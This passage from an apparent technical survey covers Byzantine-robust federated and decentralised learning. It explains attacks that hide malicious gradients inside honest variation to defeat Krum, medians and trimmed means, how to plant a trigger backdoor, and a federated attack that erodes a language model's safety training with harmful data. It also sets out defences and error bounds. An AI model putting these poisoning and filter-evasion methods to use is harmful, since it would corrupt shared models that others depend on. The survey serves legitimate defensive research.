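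### Turning the update around

The attack is more serious late in training, when the true gradient is small. Subtracting 0.92 from each honest gradient gives −0.22, −0.02, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.48, which have the same scatter but a mean of only 0.10. If both attackers send −0.22, Krum returns −0.22, the trimmed mean −0.05 and the median −0.02, so all three rules now move the parameter in the wrong direction. The plain average is 0.01, which barely moves the parameter.

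Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, built an attack on this weakness. The proofs for Krum and the median limit the distance between the rule's output and the true gradient g. But a step reduces the loss only if the output points in roughly the same direction as g, which means that their inner product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) must be positive. Once g is shorter than the permitted distance, an output can satisfy the distance limit and still point backwards. The attackers therefore all send

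−ε × (the average of the honest gradients)

and choose ε to suit the rule.

An attack on the median should use an ε large enough to put the false values beyond all the honest ones on the wrong side. The median then moves towards the honest values nearest to them. With honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and attackers at −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.1. Xie and colleagues prove that when attackers are one short of a majority, they can reverse the median's average direction once every entry of g is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1), where σ is the noise in one entry. With 25 nodes, 12 of them attackers, this threshold is 0.29σ. The true gradient shrinks during training and will eventually fall below it.

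Against Krum, ε should be small, so that the false gradients lie close to the honest ones and Krum selects one of them. The paper gives an example with six honest gradients, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers who all send −0.1. The false gradients each score 0.0244 and the best honest one scores 0.0304, so Krum picks −0.1, which lies outside the honest range and has the wrong sign.

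The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 25 nodes, of which 12 were Byzantine in the median tests and 11 in the Krum tests. The attack started after training had made some progress. The paper plots the results as curves without tabulating the lost accuracy. The median failed when ε was 0.1 or 10, and stopped making progress when the attackers sent zeros. Krum failed at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood 10. This explains why the original Krum experiments had looked reassuring, since their attackers also reversed the gradient but made it large. The mislabelled digits used to test the median were a weak attack too, probably because they produced errors on both sides of the honest values, which a median handles well.

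Xie and colleagues concluded that a rule should count as Byzantine-tolerant only if the average inner product of its output with the true gradient is never negative. This condition is not sufficient, because a server that always outputs zero would meet it. Their experiments gave the attackers 44% or 48% of the network, close to the most either rule allows, while the attacks in the next two papers needed only 20%.

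### Attacks designed for a particular rule

The attacks so far use a simple formula for the false gradient. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) instead treated choosing the false contributions as an optimisation problem. In each round, the attackers work out whether each parameter would rise or fall without the attack, then look for the contributions that would push it as far as possible the other way under the server's aggregation rule.

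For the trimmed mean, the problem has an exact solution. If a parameter would rise, all attackers send values below the lowest honest one, and if it would fall, they send values above the highest. The distance beyond the honest range doesn't affect the result, so they stay close to it to avoid detection. Attackers who cannot see the honest values estimate them from their own data and send values three to four standard deviations from the mean.

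To attack Krum, the attackers search for a suitable λ, the amount by which they move every parameter of the last shared model in the unwanted direction. They start with a λ that is certainly too large and halve it until a simulation of Krum selects their contribution. One attacker sends that contribution, and the others send slightly different versions because exact copies would be easy to spot.

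The tests used 100 nodes, 20 of them compromised, with moderately heterogeneous data. On MNIST, attackers who knew the aggregation rule but saw only their own nodes' data raised a neural network's error rate from 11% to 75% under Krum, from 6% to 14% under the trimmed mean and from 6% to 28% under the median. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes, the error rate under Krum rose from 16% to 90%, which is no better than guessing. On a harder task, classifying tissue images from colorectal cancer patients, the error rate under the trimmed mean rose from 17% to 69%. Flipping the labels on the same nodes did much less damage in most of these cases.

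The attacks' success depended heavily on knowing the server's aggregation rule. In a test with a simpler model, contributions designed for the trimmed mean did not raise Krum's error rate, and those designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's only from 12% to 15%. Keeping the rule secret might therefore give a server some protection, although Fang and colleagues point out that operators may publish it to earn participants' trust.

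They also tried a defence that assumes the server has a small trusted test set. The server computes the combined model with and without each node's contribution, then discards the contributions that do the most harm. With a version that measures harm by the loss, the trimmed mean's error rate under attack fell from 23% to 12%, the same as with no attack. Krum's error rate fell only from 72% to 58%.

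In *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), Shejwalkar and Houmansadr broke this defence with a very crude collusion in which every attacker sends an enormous vector. The robust rule inside the defence discards all these vectors, so leaving out any one attacker changes almost nothing, and that attacker appears as harmless as an honest node. The defence then includes some of the enormous vectors in the final average.

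Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's main contribution was a more careful search for false gradients that pass as honest. The attackers start from the honest average, choose a harmful direction, and find the largest step in that direction that still gets past the server. Fang and colleagues halve the step until it works, which can leave it little more than half the largest workable size. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr continue the search with ever finer adjustments, and also choose the direction to suit the dataset. They tried three directions: directly opposite the honest average, opposite to its sign on every parameter, and in proportion to each parameter's standard deviation.

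Two of their attacks do not require knowing the aggregation rule. Min-Max keeps the false gradient's distance to every honest gradient within the largest distance between any two honest ones. In the seven-node example, that largest distance is 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7, so the lowest value Min-Max allows is 0.7, which is what the attackers sent. Min-Sum instead keeps the sum of the false gradient's squared distances to the honest gradients within the largest such sum for any honest gradient.

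The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 50 nodes, 10 of them malicious, which is within the limit of every rule listed. The attackers could not see the honest gradients. Of the five attacks, only Fang's attack and the tailored attack used knowledge of the server's rule.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | Points lost: Fang | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
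| Krum | 53.5 | 19.8 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 | 43.1 |
| MultiKrum | 67.6 | 11.2 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 11.8 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 34.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 12.9 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 | 45.0 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.6 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 | 39.1 |

Each figure is an average of three training runs, and in a few cases attackers who knew less did several points better, so small differences mean little. But every rule lost at least 35 points to some attack by a fifth of the nodes. Bulyan, which the El Mhamdi group had designed to close Krum's loophole, lost 41 points to attackers who did not know the server was using it.

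The attacks did less damage in other settings. On MNIST, the median lost at most about 4 points of accuracy. On a dataset of shoppers' purchases, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* raised Krum's accuracy by 18 points, perhaps because a little added noise reduced overfitting. The attacks also weakened when the server selected only 10 of the 50 nodes in each round. The tailored attack then lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 9.8 points instead of 45.0, because many rounds included few attackers or none. More heterogeneous data strengthened the attacks in both studies, since it widens the honest spread that attackers can hide in. Whether an attacker could control a fifth of a real network depends largely on how easily one owner can register many nodes.

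These results are consistent with the theorems of 2017 and 2018, which either assume honest gradients with little noise or limit the error only up to an unstated constant. Fang and colleagues note that the published error rates still hold under their attacks, because the rates ignore constant factors and so stay the same even if the error is 100 times as large.

### Planted behaviours inside the spread

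An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor must keep the model accurate to avoid suspicion. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a shared model to label purple cars as birds by scaling up one malicious update so that it survived averaging. *A Little Is Enough* argues that this attack depends on the heterogeneous data of federated learning, where unusual updates are common. Its own attack keeps the backdoor within the spread of honest updates and works even when all nodes draw their data from the same source.

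The attackers start with their estimate of the honest average and train it further to give their chosen answer whenever the trigger appears, while keeping every parameter close to its starting value. They measure closeness in honest standard deviations (σ), so parameters on which honest nodes disagree can move more. They then cut back any parameter that has moved by more than zσ, and all of them send the result. A z of 0.2 was enough for this attack, compared with 1 or more for ruining the model.

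The trigger was a bright square, five pixels wide, in the top left corner of a picture, and the attackers wanted the model to put every picture with the square into the same class. They controlled 12 of the 51 nodes. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, with the same version of the trimmed mean as before.

| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary pictures (%) | Pictures with the square that received the attackers' label (%) |
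|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 59.6 | – |
| Plain average | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 52.5 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 51.9 | 84.3 |

A server's operator who knew what accuracy to expect could notice a loss of four to eight points, but one training a model for a new task would not know what to expect. On MNIST, all three robust rules lost less than one point of ordinary accuracy, and the backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of pictures with the square. Plain averaging again diluted the attack, but when the attackers raised z to 1 and gave the backdoor more weight, the backdoor worked every time on the plainly averaged MNIST model, which still classified 95.6% of ordinary digits correctly.

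Honest nodes do little to remove such a behaviour. If none of them has a picture with the square in the corner, their gradients do not directly correct the model's response to such pictures. A test on ordinary pictures will not reveal the behaviour either.

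## 2020–2026: better rules, and the error no rule can remove

The attacks of 2019–2021 hide false gradients within the variation among honest ones, so defences since 2020 try to reduce that variation. They average each node's gradients over time, or average gradients from different nodes before applying a robust rule. Both methods help, but when honest nodes hold different data, some error remains whichever rule the server uses.

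### Momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that rules without memory cannot remove the error from small steady biases, used momentum to supply the memory. Each honest node keeps a running average of its gradients and sends that average to the server:

mₜ = (1 − β) gₜ + β mₜ₋₁

Here β lies between 0 and 1, and a larger β gives a longer memory. With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. If a node's noise is independent from round to round, averaging reduces its standard deviation from σ to about 0.23σ. Averaging does not reduce an attacker's constant shift of one σ, so a shift that used to look like ordinary noise is now more than four standard deviations from the honest mean. With β = 0.99, it is 14 standard deviations away.

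Attackers can shrink their shift to fit the narrower spread, but then they do less harm. Momentum includes gradients from earlier rounds, when the model had different parameters, so the steps must be small enough for those gradients to stay relevant. According to the theory, the steps should get smaller and the memory longer as the number of attackers rises.

If all honest nodes draw on the same data, the error now shrinks towards zero. After T rounds, the average squared length of the true gradient is of the order of

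√(σ²/T × (1/n + δ))

where δ is the Byzantine share. With 100 nodes, ten attackers raise the bracket from 0.01 to 0.11, so training needs about 11 times as many rounds to get equally close, leaving out constants. Adding honest and Byzantine nodes in the same proportion barely helps, because δ stays at 0.1.

The same paper found that the older rules can fail even without attackers. The median, the geometric median and Krum all return a typical gradient, which can differ from the average one. In one test, 16 honest nodes trained on handwritten digits, with each digit half as common as the one before. Each node computed its gradient from a single picture, so most gradients in any round came from the two most common digits. Models trained with the median-based rules learned only those two digits, and their accuracy stopped at 75%, the share of the data those digits made up.

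Centred clipping, the paper's alternative, keeps every node's contribution but limits its size:

1. Start from a reference point v, normally the previous round's result.
2. For each node, take the difference between its vector and v. If the difference is longer than a set radius τ, shorten it to τ.
3. Average the differences and add the result to v.

In the seven-node example, the honest values are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and both attackers send −100. If v is 1.0 and τ is 0.5, the honest differences add up to 0.1 and the attackers' clipped differences to −1. The result is 1.0 − 0.9/7, or 0.87. No node can pull the result more than τ/n away from v, however large its vector. But the method depends on a good starting point. From v = 0, the same step reaches only 0.21, so the server would have to repeat it several times.

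One step takes about as much computation as a plain average and far less than Krum. Some open training runs now use a simpler related method that rescales each update by its length. The proof covers a Byzantine share δ of up to 10% and limits the expected squared error to 4,000 × δρ², where ρ² is the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. No rule can guarantee less than δρ², so the error grows with δ at the best possible rate, but the constant of 4,000 makes the bound too loose to be useful as a numerical limit. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce the constant.

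Their experiments used a larger share of attackers than the proof allows. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 nodes, of which 5 were attackers in most tests and 11 in the test of Xie and colleagues' reversed gradients. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every test. Against the *A Little Is Enough* attack, it nearly matched training without attackers.

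*Byzantines can also Learn from History* later redesigned both of those attacks to exploit the reference point, which the nodes know because the server broadcasts it. Momentum's guarantee also does not extend to every kind of training. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) studied problems in which two models train against each other. Momentum improved accuracy in the paper's experiments, but the researchers could prove only that training gets near the solution, and getting nearer requires larger samples per gradient.

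### Mixing the gradients of different nodes

Momentum reduces the noise within each node but not the differences between nodes. A children's hospital will send different gradients from a general hospital in every round, even if each hospital averages its own past gradients.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduced an attack that exploits these differences. In the mimic attack, all the Byzantine nodes copy one honest node, round after round, so that its data count several times over. The two attackers who sent 0.7 in the seven-node example did this for a single round.

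The paper's remedy, bucketing, adds a step before the robust rule. In each round, the server shuffles the nodes, divides them into buckets of size s, averages the vectors in each bucket, and applies the rule to the averages. The rule is less likely to discard an unusual node's vector when it has been averaged with others. Chen and colleagues had also averaged within groups, but bucketing draws new groups at random each round.

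Bucketing vectors in groups of s divides the variance between honest vectors by s, but it can multiply the Byzantine share by up to s, because one attacker corrupts a whole bucket. If 5 of 25 nodes are attackers, groups of two give 13 buckets, and the attackers can corrupt 5 of them, or 38%. Groups of three give 9 buckets, so the attackers could corrupt a majority.

The table shows the percentage of handwritten digits classified correctly when nodes held different digits. The test without attackers used 20 nodes, and some digits were much rarer than others. The test with the mimic attack used 25 nodes, 5 of them Byzantine, and all digits were equally common.

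| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Pairs were enough to recover much of the loss, but Krum still did badly under the mimic attack. Plain averaging did at least as well as any robust rule against that attack, because copies of an honest gradient cannot move an average far.

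*Fixing by Mixing* objects that bucketing depends on a favourable random shuffle, and uses nearest neighbours instead of random groups. The server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the mixed vectors. If the two attackers in the seven-node example send −100, each honest value becomes 1.02, the exact honest mean, and each attacker's becomes about −39.5. Krum and the median then both return 1.02, instead of the 0.9 they return without mixing. If the attackers send 0.7, the improvement is smaller, with Krum returning 0.80 instead of 0.70.

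The paper tested mixing on digits with 17 nodes, 4 of them Byzantine, using momentum and extremely heterogeneous data. The table gives each method's accuracy under the worst of five attacks. Plain averaging with no attack reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
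| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing gave every rule its highest worst-case accuracy, but not its highest accuracy under every attack. Against a tuned version of *A Little Is Enough*, the geometric median reached 92% alone and 81% with mixing. Each figure is also the highest accuracy at any point in training, which makes the results look better. Bucketing could do little to help, because four attackers in a network of 17 can corrupt four of the nine pairs. Even the best combination lost 19 points on a dataset that is easy for modern methods.

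### The robustness coefficient

Earlier theorems measured robustness in different ways, which made the rules hard to compare. *Fixing by Mixing* introduced a single measure, the robustness coefficient κ. A rule F has coefficient κ if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F − mean(S)‖² ≤ κ × var(S)

where var(S) is the average squared distance of the group's vectors from their mean. In words, the squared distance between the rule's output and the mean of any group that might be the honest one is at most κ times that group's variance. The condition covers every possible group because the server does not know which nodes are honest.

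In the seven-node example, the honest values have a variance of 0.054. When both attackers send 0.7, Krum's output is 0.32 below the honest mean, a squared error of 0.102. Krum's κ for seven nodes and two attackers must therefore be at least 0.102/0.054, or about 1.9.

No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). Suppose that 90 of 100 nodes send 0, ten send 1, and f is 10. If the honest nodes are the 90 that sent 0, their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the honest nodes could instead be the ten that sent 1 and 80 of the others, with a mean of 0.111 and a variance of 0.099. The inputs are the same, so the rule still returns 0, and its squared error is 0.0123. That is one-eighth of the variance, which matches f/(n − 2f) = 10/80.

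This minimum shrinks to zero as f does, and a good rule's coefficient should do the same. The trimmed mean's does. The proven coefficients of Krum and both medians do not fall below about 1 even with very few attackers, because these rules discard or underweight honest nodes whether or not anyone cheats. Nearest-neighbour mixing corrects this. If a rule has coefficient κ, then with mixing it has at most

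8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1)

For one attacker among 100 nodes, this reduces Krum's guarantee from 6.06 to 0.57. For ten attackers it gives 6.9, slightly worse than the 6.75 for Krum alone. The theorem therefore explains the benefit of mixing only when attackers are few. The large gains in the experiment above, where almost a quarter of the nodes were attackers, were measured but are not explained by the theorem.

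### Why some error remains

A low κ does not give an accurate model if the honest nodes disagree. Let G² be a limit on the average squared distance between each honest node's gradient, computed on all its data, and the average of these gradients. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that after T rounds of training, the best model found has a squared gradient of at most

4κG² + C/T

where C depends on the starting point and the shape of the loss function. The second term vanishes with more training and the first does not. For ten attackers among 100 nodes, the first term is 27G² with the paper's coefficient for Krum, and would be 0.5G² with the lowest coefficient possible.

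Karimireddy and colleagues had proved in their work on bucketing that this is no accident of the method. Whatever algorithm the server uses, there are training problems on which the squared gradient stays at or above the order of

(f/n) × G²

A version of the previous example shows where this error, called the heterogeneity floor, comes from. Suppose 100 hospitals train a model with one parameter, x, and each hospital's loss is ½(x − a)², where a is the value that suits its own patients. Ninety hospitals report data for which a is 0, and ten report data for which a is 1. At most ten of the 100 hospitals are malicious.

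The ten may be attackers who invented their data, in which case the right answer is 0. Or they may be honest children's hospitals, and ten of the other 90 may be attackers who behave like ordinary hospitals, in which case the right answer is the average of 80 zeros and ten ones, or 0.111. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so its safest choice is halfway, at 0.056, because any other answer is further from the truth in one of the cases. The squared gradient at this point is 0.0031, about 3% of the G² of 0.099 in the second case.

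More training cannot help, because the server already knows each hospital's reported loss exactly. Adding patients of the same kind at each hospital would not change the value of a, and adding hospitals in the same proportions would not help the server tell the two cases apart. To do that, the server would need outside information, such as proof that a hospital's records are real.

The error floor disappears if one model can suit every honest node perfectly. As training approaches that model, all honest gradients shrink to zero and differ less and less, so a persistent attacker stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large neural networks often have enough parameters for this, and prove that training can then reach the exact optimum. But their theorem applies only if honest gradients stay similar enough during training. With a tenth of the nodes Byzantine and the best possible aggregation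 rule, honest gradients must typically differ from their average by less than about 41% of its length. The gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) each differ from their average by 141% of its length, so the theorem would not cover them.

The constant G also describes real data only crudely. When nodes fit linear regressions to different data, the differences between their gradients can grow without limit as the parameters move away from the solution, so no fixed G works everywhere. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) therefore adds a term that grows with the size of the average gradient, and its error bounds match experiments more closely.

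### MultiKrum's guarantee

MultiKrum, the variant of Krum that averages several gradients, had been popular since 2017, but no one had proved it robust until Bareilles and colleagues did so in 2026. They also introduced κ*, the smallest κ for which a rule satisfies the condition. A published κ might be much higher than κ*, because a rule that satisfies the condition for κ = 5 also satisfies it for κ = 6.

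They could not calculate κ* exactly for either rule, but they proved limits on both sides. For Krum, the upper limit is

(√2 + 1)² × (n − f)/(n − 2f)

which replaces the earlier factor of 6 with about 5.83. The table applies their formulas to 100 nodes, with MultiKrum averaging n − f gradients.

| Byzantine nodes among 100 | Lowest κ* possible for any rule | Krum's κ* | MultiKrum's κ* |
|---|---|---|---|
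| 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 to 5.89 | 0.04 to 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.20 to 6.56 | 0.50 to 2.62 |
| 40 | 2 | 4.45 to 17.5 | 2 to 17.3 |

The ranges overlap, so they do not prove that MultiKrum is always better, but its guarantee is clearly stronger when attackers are few and barely stronger when there are 40. Krum's lower limit comes from cases such as 49 nodes sending 1 and 51 sending 0, where Krum picks 0 although the honest mean may be above one half. With few attackers, MultiKrum's upper limit improves on Krum's only once it averages more than about 17% of the gradients, so averaging two or three would not improve the guarantee.

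MultiKrum's upper limit is a multiple of the variance among honest nodes' gradients, so when those gradients are noisy or heterogeneous, it is still vulnerable to the attacks that reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 35 points.

### A recent defence and its failures

*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tries to recognise honest updates by their direction. Over many rounds, the combined updates tend to lie close to a small set of directions in the space of all parameters. SpectralKrum estimates these directions from the last 50 combined updates. In each round, the server describes every new update by its components along them and uses Krum's scores to select several updates. It then discards any selected update with too large a component in other directions and averages the rest.

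The test used CIFAR-10 and 100 nodes with very different data. Each round drew ten nodes, and the table covers the runs with two attackers. It gives the percentage accuracy averaged over all rounds, so slow learning lowers the score, as does a poor final model. The steering attack keeps false updates close to the usual directions and was built to defeat methods of this kind. DnC-PMF is an earlier filter that also identifies the main directions of the updates.

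| Rule | No attack | Mislabelled data | Min-Max | Steering attack | Time per round (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 7 |
| MultiKrum | 51.7 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 8 |
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 57.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 | 76 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2 | 55.8 | 51.8 | 45.2 | 406 |
| DnC-PMF | 51.6 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.1 | 167 |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 1,312 |

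SpectralKrum beat the geometric median by ten points under the steering attack, but MultiKrum did slightly better than SpectralKrum in a fraction of the time. With mislabelled data, SpectralKrum was 18 points behind the geometric median. Tripathi and colleagues explain that such data produce updates that lie along the usual directions, so the filter cannot detect them. They do not claim that SpectralKrum is better in general.

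SpectralKrum also scored higher under five of the six attacks tested than under no attack, so small differences in the table probably reflect chance. The clearest result is that the choice of rule matters a lot even without attackers, since Krum then scored 31 points lower than the geometric median.

### Whether false gradients do more harm than poisoned data

A node that computes its gradient correctly on poisoned data has less freedom than one that can send anything. In earlier theory, the two do similar damage to training error, the model's error on the honest nodes' own data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, instead studied generalisation, the gap between performance on the training data and on new data.

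One study measured instability, meaning how much the finished model can change when one honest node replaces one training example. A model that depends heavily on single examples tends to do worse on new ones. The study's rule averages the n − f gradients that agree most closely, where n is the number of nodes and f is the number that are Byzantine. Byzantine nodes that poison their data add instability of the order of f/(n − f). If they can send arbitrary gradients and make up at least a third of the nodes, they can add instability of at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)).

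The difference comes from the attacker's ability to react. A Byzantine node can observe the honest messages, detect the effect of one changed example, and switch to a different false gradient, so a tiny change in the data can send training the opposite way. A node with poisoned data must fix its dataset in advance, and the loss function limits the size of its gradients.

For 15 nodes, the formulas give a ratio of damage from false gradients to damage from bad data of about 2 with five misbehaving nodes and 3 with seven, leaving out constants. In a numerical test with the same number of nodes, false gradients did more harm for every number of attackers from one to seven. But both the theory and the test used an artificial problem with one parameter, designed to bring out the worst case, and it remains open whether the gap grows in the same way when fewer than one-third of nodes misbehave.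 If the result carries over to real models, requiring nodes to prove that they computed their gradients from a fixed dataset would reduce the harm they can do, though they could still choose bad data.

### Tests on language models

Almost all these experiments train models to classify small images. Language models may be harder to protect. Karimireddy and colleagues warn that gradients in language tasks often include rare, very large values. A median or Krum discards such values even when they come from honest nodes and are informative.

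Tests on language models have begun, mostly at small scale. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies the geometric median to the nodes' momentum. Its language experiments include two Byzantine nodes among nine and measure how well the model predicts unseen text. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) tests a defence on Llama-3.2, a model with about 1.2 billion parameters, by having it sort texts into four or ten topics. Neither measure would show whether a chatbot had learned to give harmful answers.

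When nodes jointly train a model to follow instructions, the concern is that the model will learn to give harmful answers. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes an attack in which malicious nodes run the agreed program correctly but train on harmful examples, which software can generate automatically. The attack seriously weakened the model's safety training, and the server could hardly distinguish the malicious updates from the honest ones. In the paper's defence, the server waits until joint training ends, then uses a language model to generate examples of safe behaviour and trains the shared model on them, without trying to identify the malicious updates.

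*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) is more optimistic about detection. Its nodes keep the main model fixed and train only a small set of added parameters (a LoRA update). The server uses patterns in these updates to identify suspicious nodes and give them less weight. Such a filter must still distinguish harmful data from merely unusual data, the same difficulty that produces the heterogeneity floor.

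## 2018–2023: training without a trusted server, and false identities

Krum, centred clipping and similar rules run on a server that every node trusts. Without such a server, each node must apply the rule itself, and a Byzantine node can send different messages to different nodes.

Suppose the nodes in the seven-node example train this way. The honest gradients are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and each honest node applies the trimmed mean. The two attackers send −100 to three honest nodes and 100 to the other two. The first three nodes get 0.87 and the other two get 1.17. Both results are reasonable, but the honest nodes no longer hold the same model. In the next round they compute gradients at different parameters, and the attackers can push them further apart. This drift matters for neural networks because averaging two networks that perform well can produce one that performs poorly.

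### Agreeing on an average

The honest nodes could try to agree on exactly the same vector in every round. That is expensive, and no method can guarantee it in an asynchronous network, where messages may take any length of time and a silent attacker looks the same as a slow honest node. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, showed that training needs only a weaker condition, which they call averaging agreement. If Δ is the largest distance between any two honest nodes' vectors at the start, then at the end

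- the largest distance between any two must be at most Δ/2ᴺ, and
- their average must have moved by at most C × Δ.

The nodes choose N according to how closely they need to agree, and C measures how far the attackers can shift the average. In the example, Δ starts at 0.7, and one round of trimmed means reduces it to 0.3. If the nodes exchange their results and repeat the process, and the attackers repeat their attack, Δ falls to 0.2 and then to 0.13. Meanwhile, the honest nodes' average moves from 1.02 towards 0.87.

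An older condition, approximate agreement, also requires every result to lie within the region spanned by the honest vectors, which averaging agreement does not. For a model with d parameters and f attackers, meeting this requirement takes more than f(d + 2) nodes, so a million parameters and one attacker would require over a million nodes.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues build a training method from it:

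1. Each node computes a gradient using its own copy of the model.
2. The nodes run averaging agreement on the gradients, with more rounds as training goes on.
3. Each node uses its result to update its copy.
4. The nodes run averaging agreement on the copies themselves, which at least halves the distances between them.

The squared gradient then falls to about C²K², where K is the largest difference between two honest nodes' true gradients. This is another form of the heterogeneity floor. The paper also proves the converse, that any method for this kind of training can perform averaging agreement. If node j's loss is the squared distance from its vector xⱼ, training finds the average of the vectors. Any limit on averaging agreement therefore also limits training.

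The table gives the conditions for two methods and, in brackets, the largest possible f among 100 nodes. In a synchronous network, messages arrive within a known time.

| Method | Asynchronous network | Synchronous network |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | n ≥ 6f + 1 (16) | n ≥ 4f + 1 (24) |
| Trimmed mean with reliable broadcast | n ≥ 3f + 1 (33) | n ≥ 2f + 1 (49) |

Minimum-diameter averaging takes the average of the most tightly packed set of vectors. It is the more accurate of the two methods, but the time needed to find that set grows exponentially with the size of the network. The other method first uses reliable broadcast, a protocol that prevents a Byzantine node from sending two versions of its vector. No asynchronous method can work if a third or more of the nodes may be Byzantine.

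In tests on image classifiers, with the methods set to tolerate one Byzantine node, minimum-diameter averaging slowed training by a factor of up to 1.7 when nodes had similar data, and by almost three times that factor when their data differed. The trimmed mean with reliable broadcast slowed training by a factor of more than ten.

### Policy gradients

*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) applied averaging agreement to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A node runs the policy for an episode, adds up the rewards, and computes a policy gradient, which shows how to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The nodes exchange gradients and parameters but not recordings of episodes, which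 for a self-driving car could include a lot of video.

With a trusted server, the method tolerates any share of Byzantine nodes below one half. If there is no such server, each node does the server's work for itself, and all nodes run averaging agreement on their parameters at the end of each round. The method then tolerates only a share below one quarter, the same limit as for minimum-diameter averaging in a synchronous network. Removing the server need not lower the limit this far, since the trimmed mean with reliable broadcast tolerates almost half in a synchronous network, though its average is less accurate.

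Training also takes longer without a server. If a fixed share of nodes is Byzantine, the number of episodes each node needs to reach a gradient of length ε grows as 1/ε³ with a server and 1/ε⁴ without. Halving ε therefore takes 8 times as many episodes with a server and 16 times as many without. The two rates are the same when every node is honest.

Jordan and colleagues tested 13 nodes, 3 of them Byzantine, on two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. The attackers took random actions, sent large random vectors, or colluded to make the average gradient zero. In every case the network learned almost as fast as an unattacked one that used plain averaging, and faster than a single honest node. But these attacks are fairly crude. To cancel ten honest gradients, each of three colluders must send a reversed gradient more than three times the normal length,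 which is much easier to detect than one within the spread of the honest gradients.

### Why connections matter

The methods above require every node to exchange messages with every other. In many networks, a node can reach only a few neighbours and repeatedly averages its vector with theirs, as in Lian and colleagues' algorithm. This is called gossip averaging. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, made this robust by using each node's own model as the reference point for centred clipping:

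xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (xᵢ + clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τ))

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight that node i gives to node j, and clip shortens any difference longer than τ to τ. Suppose a node at 1.0 has honest neighbours at 0.9 and 1.1 and an attacker at −100, and all four weights, including the node's own, are equal. Plain gossip would move the node to −24.25, while clipped gossip with τ = 0.2 would move it to 0.95.

The number of attackers matters less in such a network than their position. The theory uses δ, the largest share of weight that any honest node gives to Byzantine neighbours, and γ, the spectral gap, which measures how quickly information spreads among honest nodes. If the honest nodes form two disconnected groups, γ is 0, and if each is directly connected to all the others, it is 1. The squared gradient falls to the order of

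δG²/γ²

where G² measures data heterogeneity as before. Halving γ therefore quadruples the remaining error. The theorem also requires δ to be small compared with γ².

He and colleagues prove that a badly placed attacker can defeat any method. Suppose two equal groups of honest nodes, A and B, of any size, have a single link between them, and one Byzantine node has a link to each group. Every node in A holds the value 0. In one case, every node in B also holds 0, and the attacker pretends to connect to a third group whose nodes all hold 1. In the other case, B's nodes hold 1 and the attacker's imaginary group holds 0. Group A receives the same messages in both cases, but the honest average is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so A's estimate must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

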